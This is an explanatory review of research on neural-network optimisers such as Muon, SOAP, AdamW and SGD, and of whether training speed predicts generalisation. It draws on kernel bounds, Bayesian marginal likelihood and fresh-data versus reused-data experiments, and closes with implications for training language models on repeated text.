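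No optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, although earlier papers had reported speedups of 2 times or more. Muon, SOAP and the other matrix methods were the fastest, but at 1.2 billion parameters they were only about 1.1 times as fast as AdamW. Muon was best with up to about 80 training tokens (word fragments) per parameter, and SOAP did better than Muon with more data. Rankings sometimes reversed while the learning rate was falling, so a faster start didn't guarantee a lower final loss.

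Training and validation losses moved together for all the optimisers, as expected in one-pass training. The data set had about 4 trillion tokens and the longest run of the largest model used 193 billion, so training did not need to reuse data and the models had little chance to overfit. Downstream performance was also similar. The 1.2-billion-parameter models averaged 67.15% on ten language benchmarks with AdamW and 66.98% with Muon.

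SGD trains language models so slowly that it's hard to compare its generalisation with that of faster optimisers. In *When and Why Muon Wins*, Tao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 1.34 billion parameters and got a validation loss of 3.22 with Muon and 6.22 with SGD with momentum. The model trained with Muon therefore assigned about 20 times as much probability to the correct next token, on a geometric average. On a small CIFAR-10 classifier, Muon's advantage had almost vanished by the end of training.

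Tao and colleagues explain the difference by the shape of the gradient noise, which they found was concentrated in a few directions of each weight matrix in the language models but spread almost evenly in the image classifier. They proved that, in the worst case, SGD needs between $m$ and $m^2$ times as many gradients as Muon to reach an accurate solution, where $m$ is the smaller dimension of the weight matrix. The factor is largest when the noise is most concentrated. The theorem concerns the speed of optimisation, not test error on a fixed data set.

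### Does the optimiser change what a network learns?

Networks with similar losses can have learned different solutions. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) compared the order in which GD and a simplified Muon learn the components of a two-layer linear network. From small starting weights, GD learns the components one by one, taking time proportional to $1/s$ for a component of strength $s$. The simplified Muon learns them simultaneously, each in time proportional to $\sqrt s$. If the strengths are 1 and 0.01, GD takes 100 times as long to learn the weak component as the strong one, whereas the simplified Muon learns the weak component in a tenth of the time it takes to learn the strong one.

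Learning one component at a time favours simple solutions. To test whether this matters, Dragutinović and colleagues built a network with seven sources of input and seven of output, connected through one shared layer. The same simple rule linked every input source to every output source, but training covered only 14 of the 49 pairs. SGD and the simplified Muon both fitted the training pairs perfectly, but the network trained with SGD learned the shared rule and applied it to the unseen pairs, while the one trained with the simplified Muon memorised the training pairs.

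They also trained a small transformer to count in a cycle of eight numbers with steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. The model handled the unseen step of −2 almost as well as the step of 2 when trained with SGD, but did badly on −2 when trained with the full version of Muon.

Muon can also generalise better than SGD. In another experiment, Dragutinović and colleagues added a pixel to images of handwritten digits, in a position that gave away the label, and then tested the networks on images without it. SGD did better when the training pixel had been faint, because it had learned the stronger feature, the digit, first. When the pixel had been intense, it was the stronger feature, and Muon did better because it learned both the pixel and the digit.

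Batch size also matters. *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) found that noise from small batches makes Muon go back to learning components one after another when it reconstructs simple matrices. But noise isn't always enough, since the simplified Muon also used random batches in the test with unseen pairs.

Ruan and colleagues reached a more favourable view of Muon using larger networks and realistic data. They gave every optimiser the same training budget and tuned each one separately. Muon had the best average accuracy on corrupted images for both of their ImageNet classifiers. When they froze the trained networks and fitted a new classifier on top for each of four other image tasks, Muon's features matched or beat those from Adam and SGD on every task. They also proved that, for a simplified linear classifier trained with infinitesimal steps, Muon separates the classes by a wider margin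 than Adam at any given training loss, and by a wider margin than GD unless the loss becomes extremely small.

These studies disagree about what a good solution looks like. Ruan and colleagues measured the effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions that a network's internal features use. In their vision transformer it averaged 6.9 with Muon, 3.4 with SGD and 1.9 with Adam, and they attribute Muon's better transfer to this variety. Dragutinović and colleagues also found a higher rank with the simplified Muon, but in their work it was a sign of memorising. Varied features help with new tasks that need different features, but they are a drawback when a single shared rule would explain everything.

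A lower rank can also help a network remember earlier tasks. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on three versions of the handwritten-digit task in turn, using SGD, AdamW and Shampoo, each tuned separately. The networks trained with Shampoo had lower rank and forgot less of the earlier versions. Pascanu and colleagues argue that researchers should choose optimisers for the solutions they produce as well as for their speed.

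Flatness doesn't predict which optimiser generalises best either. In *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability*, with a learning-rate schedule, a variant of Muon had the best validation accuracy, 0.94, although Muon's solutions were sharper than those of SGD and Adam. Sharpness was related to the generalisation gap among runs of the same optimiser but didn't predict differences between optimisers.

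Muon's speed may be most useful early in training. *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026) reports that on a small digit classifier, Muon reduced the training loss fastest for about 400 steps. Its loss then kept oscillating, while the losses of Adam and GD with momentum continued to fall. A run that switched from Muon to Adam after 40 steps ended with a lower training loss than Adam alone and the highest test accuracy of the methods compared.

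## Does training speed predict which network generalises better?

Practitioners have to choose a network design as well as an optimiser and learning rate. If designs that fit the training data in fewer steps reliably made fewer mistakes on new examples, or reliably made more, practitioners could rank designs from their training curves alone, without held-out test data.

### Counting steps to a fixed loss

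Jiang and colleagues tested this on 2,187 networks that differed in batch size, learning rate, weight decay, depth, width, optimiser (SGD with momentum, Adam or RMSProp) and dropout, which switches off a random share of a network's units at every training step. They trained each network on CIFAR-10 until its cross-entropy reached 0.01, and discarded the under 5% that never reached it. Nearly all the others had a training accuracy above 99%, so the generalisation gap is almost the same as the test error.

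Over all pairs of networks, the agreement between the ranking by gap and the ranking by number of steps to a loss of 0.1 was −0.26, so networks that took more steps tended to have a smaller gap. Ignoring ties, the slower network had the smaller gap in 63% of pairs. The table splits the result by the one setting in which the networks differed, and also gives results for the number of steps from a loss of 0.1 to 0.01.

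| Networks that differ in | Steps to a loss of 0.1 | Steps from 0.1 to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | −0.86 | −0.07 |
| Batch size | −0.66 | −0.15 |
| Weight decay | −0.63 | −0.05 |
| Learning rate | −0.26 | −0.01 |
| Optimiser | −0.03 | +0.07 |
| Width | +0.04 | −0.02 |
| Depth | +0.44 | +0.11 |
| Average of the seven | −0.28 | −0.02 |
| Any setting (all pairs) | −0.26 | −0.09 |

A slow start therefore went with better generalisation on average, and Jiang's team suggest that difficulty early in training benefits the final network. Dropout and weight decay could explain the pattern more simply. In the table, networks with more dropout almost always had a smaller gap, and those with more weight decay usually did. Both techniques also make the training set harder to fit, so they raise the number of steps as well as lowering the gap, and the extra steps may not be what lowers it.

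Depth had the opposite effect. Deeper networks nearly always had a smaller generalisation gap and tended to reach a loss of 0.1 sooner, so choosing the slower network would usually have meant choosing the shallower one, which generalised worse.

The second column matters for claims like Dutta and Rakshit's about how fast a network approaches its minimum. The stretch of training from 0.1 to 0.01 is the closer of the two to that final approach, and its length had almost no relationship with the gap.

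Jiang and colleagues also measured how much the step count helps predict which of two networks has the smaller generalisation gap when the values of up to two settings are already known. On a scale from 0 (no help) to 1 (full prediction), the number of steps to reach a loss of 0.1 scored 0.013 in the least favourable case, and the number of steps from 0.1 to 0.01 scored 0.003. Their best measure, a form of sharpness that scales each disturbance to the size of the weight, scored 0.054, which is still low but about four times the score for steps to 0.1.

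Five repetitions on CIFAR-10 gave nearly identical results. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the average over the seven settings was similar, at −0.25, but the agreement over all pairs was 0.003, so the step count was useless for comparing two networks picked at random. The likely reason is that the effect of depth cancelled the effects of dropout, batch size and weight decay. Among SVHN networks that differed only in depth, the agreement was +0.96, so the slower network had the larger gap in about 98% of pairs.

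Later work on similar measures also found that how well they predict generalisation depends on what differs between the networks. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, trained three kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and tested them on clean and corrupted images. They measured optimisation by the size and variance of the gradients, not by step count. In the 2019 experiment, gradient variance at the end of training had been a better predictor than step count. When two versions of a network differed only in learning rate, many measures ranked them no better than chance on corrupted images. Pairs that differed in weight decay were easier to rank.

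Nakai and colleagues also used each measure to pick one trained network from each of 26 groups. A choice scored 0 if that network lost the least accuracy in its group between the training images and the altered test images, and 1 if it lost the most. The best sharpness measure scored 0.13 on average, accuracy on held-out clean images scored 0.18, and a random choice scored 0.39. With so few groups, the difference between 0.13 and 0.18 is within the margin of error, so accuracy on held-out images did about as well as the best indirect measure.

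### One matrix for speed and for a guarantee

Theory gives a reason to expect the opposite relationship, in which the faster learner is the better one. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) covers very wide networks trained by GD with small steps. Let $K$ be the matrix of kernel similarities between the $n$ training examples, with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and eigenvectors $v_i$, and let $y$ list the labels. After $k$ steps, the squared training error is about

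$$\sum_i (1-\eta\lambda_i)^{2k}\,(v_i\cdot y)^2,$$

and the test loss of the fully trained network, for a loss between 0 and 1, is at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,y^\top K^{-1}y}{n}}, \qquad y^\top K^{-1}y = \sum_i\frac{(v_i\cdot y)^2}{\lambda_i}.$$

Labels that lie along large eigenvalues make the error fall quickly and also make the bound small.

Suppose there are 1,000 examples with labels of 1 or −1, and that $K$ has one eigenvalue of 250 and 999 eigenvalues of 0.25. If the labels lie entirely along the top eigenvector, GD with a learning rate of 0.004 fits them in one step, and the bound is 0.09. If the labels are random, they spread evenly over all the eigenvectors. GD needs about 4,600 steps to remove 99% of the error in most directions, and the bound is 2.8, which is uninformative.

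The bound can still rise when training speed barely changes. If 1% of the squared length of the label vector lies along the eigenvectors with small eigenvalues, the squared training error falls by 99% in the first step, so by most measures training is as fast as before. But the bound rises from 0.09 to 0.30, because it divides each part of the labels by its eigenvalue. The example also compares two sets of labels for one network, whereas two different networks have different matrices.

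### The area under the learning curve

A Bayesian argument connects speed with model choice more directly. A Bayesian model starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over its weights, and updates that distribution with every example. Its marginal likelihood is the probability that it gives to the whole training set before it has seen any of it. By the product rule of probability,

$$\log P(D) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(D_i \mid D_1,\dots,D_{i-1}).$$

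Each term, with its sign reversed, is the model's loss on example $i$ after learning only from the earlier examples. The sum of these losses is the area under a learning curve, with the number of examples on the horizontal axis. A model that needs few examples to predict well has a small area under this curve and a high marginal likelihood.

Lyle, Schut and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection*, developed this into a way of choosing models from their training losses. In linear models, running GD from randomly drawn starting weights can produce exact samples from the posterior distribution, so the losses along such runs give a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood. They tested the method by choosing how many of 30 inputs a model should use when only 15 carried information about the output. Their estimates led to the same choice as the exact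 marginal likelihood. They also point out that the quantity $y^\top K^{-1}y$ in Arora and colleagues' bound appears in the marginal likelihood of a Gaussian process, the Bayesian counterpart of a very wide network.

The argument is only a conjecture for ordinary networks. If a step on one batch also lowers the loss on other batches, the network has probably learned something that the examples share, and the training loss falls quickly. Lyle and colleagues trained several small convolutional networks on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and added up each network's batch losses over training. A lower sum correlated strongly with a lower test loss, though they describe this evidence as preliminary. The sum keeps its Bayesian meaning only during the first epoch, because after that the network has already seen every example.

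In this argument, speed means the number of examples a model needs, whereas Jiang's team counted the steps taken to reach a given training loss. These measures can differ when training reuses data.

### When the faster learner has the lower marginal likelihood

Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) showed in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* that a model that learns from fewer examples can have a lower marginal likelihood, and that a model with a lower marginal likelihood can generalise better.

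Models C and D estimate the unknown mean of a bell curve with a variance of 1 from 100 examples that average exactly 0. The true mean is also 0. Model C has an almost flat prior for the mean, centred on 0 with a variance of a million. Model D has a narrow prior, centred on 0.5 with a variance of 0.01. Model C has a reasonable estimate after a single example, and its estimate after all 100 is 0. Model D's prior counts for as much as the 100 examples, so its final estimate is 0.25.

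Model C learns faster and predicts better, yet the marginal likelihood of model D is about 14 times as high, mainly because of the first example. Model C spreads its initial probability over a very wide range, so its loss on that example is about 7.8, compared with about 1.5 for model D. Model C's better predictions on the other 99 examples make up for only part of this gap.

The problem also occurs with ordinary priors. Lotfi and colleagues generated 100 noisy points from a sum of waves with nine frequencies, then compared a model with all nine frequencies against a model with only three. The larger model predicted new points better once it had seen about 50, but the smaller one had predicted better before that, and the marginal likelihood counts those early losses in full. At 100 points, the smaller model predicted worse, but its marginal likelihood was more than ten billion times as high,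 and it stayed higher until there were 297 points.

To fix this, they leave the early terms out of the sum, so that it measures only how well the model predicts after learning from most of the data. On 25 image classifiers, this shortened sum agreed with test accuracy whichever prior they used. The full marginal likelihood, which they had to approximate, agreed with test accuracy under a narrow prior but disagreed under broad ones, although the choice of prior hardly affected the accuracy itself. Among six standard networks, DenseNet121 and GoogLeNet trained faster than ResNet-18 and VGG19 but ranked below them when there was more data.

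The part of this criticism about starting points is weaker for ordinary classifiers. A ten-class network with small initial outputs gives every class about the same probability, so its loss starts near 2.3 whatever its design, and differences in the starting point can't decide the comparison. Two learning curves that start together can still cross, though, as they did for the models with three and nine frequencies. The area under them then depends on a stage of learning that no longer matters.

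### Learning quickly from fresh data

Nakkiran and colleagues found a kind of speed that predicts test error much better. They split the test error of a network after $t$ steps into two parts:

$$\text{test error} = \text{test error with fresh data} + \text{difference due to reuse}.$$

The first part is the test error the same network would have after the same $t$ steps if every batch contained new examples. It measures how quickly the network learns the task itself. The second part is the extra test error from training repeatedly on a fixed set.

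Measuring the parts separately required far more images than CIFAR-10 contains, so they sampled 6 million synthetic images from a generative model of CIFAR-10, labelled them with an accurate classifier and called the result CIFAR-5m. They could then compare 100 epochs on 50,000 images with one pass over 5 million, each taking about 39,000 steps. They stopped the comparison early if the run on reused images reached a training error of 1%, since that run then had little left to learn.

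Soft error is one minus the probability that the network gives to the correct class. For 500 random convolutional architectures with between 70,000 and 5.5 million parameters, the soft errors of the two runs were often within three percentage points of each other. The result also held approximately for real photographs of dogs and birds, where one run used 10,000 images for 120 epochs and the other used 155,000 images for fewer than eight.

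Architectures that learn quickly from fresh data also tend to generalise well from limited data. A convolutional network with 6.6 million parameters was compared with a fully connected network with 1.2 billion, which can represent every function that the convolutional one can. Both fitted 50,000 images almost perfectly, but the convolutional network made far fewer mistakes on new ones. The usual explanation is that SGD's implicit regularisation leads the convolutional network to a better fit. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the convolutional network also learned much faster when every training image was new, and that its test error followed nearly the same path when training images were reused. Pretraining on other images also sped up learning on fresh data and lowered the test error after training on reused data.

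A network's final test error depends on how fast its error falls when it trains on fresh data and on how long it can train on reused examples before fitting them. Suppose a network trained on fresh data would have a test error of 12% after 10,000 steps and 8% after 20,000. If it instead reuses a fixed training set and fits it after 10,000 steps, its test error ends near 12%. A better architecture might reach 8% in those 10,000 steps. The original network could also reach about 8% if something delayed the fit until step 20,000.

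Data augmentation, such as random flips and crops, can delay the point at which a network fits its reused training images. For a ResNet-18, it did this while barely changing learning on fresh images, but it slowed learning on fresh images for a fully connected network and for AlexNet, an early convolutional design. A larger training set also takes longer to fit, so the network learns as it would on fresh data for longer.

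This account could also explain the mixed signs in the results of Jiang and colleagues. Dropout and weight decay may lower test error mainly by delaying the fit to the training set, so that slower training goes with lower test error. Extra depth may help mainly by speeding up learning of the task, which would reverse the correlation. Nobody measured the learning speed of those networks on fresh data, so this remains a conjecture.

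### Where the correspondence fails

The difference between the two runs was larger with few examples and without augmentation. It can also be large when test error rises and then falls again during training, a pattern researchers call epoch-wise double descent.

Least squares gives a clear example of fast training without good generalisation. Nakkiran and colleagues took 1,000 Gaussian input features, 10 with a variance of 1 and the rest with a variance of 0.1, and an output equal to one of the first ten. With fresh data, five steps of GD at a learning rate of 0.1 reduce the squared error to about 11% of its starting value, and the error then continues to fall towards zero. With only 20 training examples, GD fits them within a few steps, but by a standard approximation for large problems its final test error is roughly 70% of the starting value, because 20 examples don't contain enough information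 about 1,000 weights.

In the other linear example, with 100 training examples, the output was the sign of that input instead of its value. No linear function can represent this exactly, so a substantial error remains even with unlimited data. The two runs stayed close, although the generalisation gap grew. Good performance on fresh data therefore does not guarantee good performance on reused data, even in a model whose theory is complete.

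The comparison also depends on the error measure. For the image classifiers, the two runs' test losses diverged sharply while their soft errors stayed close. A network that keeps training on examples it has already fitted becomes more confident, even in its wrong predictions. Suppose a network gets 10% of new images wrong. If the probability it gives the correct class on those images falls from 0.1 to 0.0001, its soft error rises by only about one percentage point, but those images' contribution to the average cross-entropy rises from 0.23 to 0.92.

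### One pass over text

Large language models have mostly been trained in the fresh-data setting. When a model reads a batch for the first time, its loss on that batch before the update is an unbiased estimate of its test loss. The training curve is therefore a noisy estimate of the test curve. If speed means the loss after a given amount of data, it predicts generalisation almost trivially, because of two models that have read the same text, the one with the lower training loss also generalises better. Training and validation losses moved together in Wen and colleagues' comparison of optimisers.

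An early lead is weaker evidence. In the same comparison, rankings sometimes reversed while the learning rate was falling, and the learning curves of Lotfi and colleagues' two wave models also crossed. Predicting from a short run which network will do better in a long one means extrapolating the curves, and a fast start doesn't show how they will continue.

The fresh-data account also helps explain why the same designs succeed at very different scales. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that ResNet-101 was competitive both on 50,000 images, which it can memorise, and on a billion, which it can't. A good architecture helps by learning quickly when there are a billion images, where the generalisation gap is small, and by generalising well when there are 50,000. If speed on fresh data largely determines both, a single ranking of architectures can hold at both scales.

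When a language model trains on the same text more than once, a faster fall in training loss is no longer evidence of better generalisation, because the loss can fall as the model memorises the text. Repeated passes are becoming more common as training becomes limited by data. The earlier results on data reuse in linear regression and in worst-case convex problems differ widely on how many passes are safe, and neither set of results covers transformers.

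The hundred passes in the image experiments don't establish that number for text either. Those runs used random crops and flips, so the network rarely saw exactly the same picture twice, and the agreement with fresh data was worse without them. The two image runs also agreed in soft error but diverged in cross-entropy, which developers use to train and compare language models. A language model trained on repeated text could therefore choose the right next word about as often as one trained on fresh text and still have a clearly higher test loss. Developers who repeat data need a held-out set to detect this, because the training loss will keep improving.
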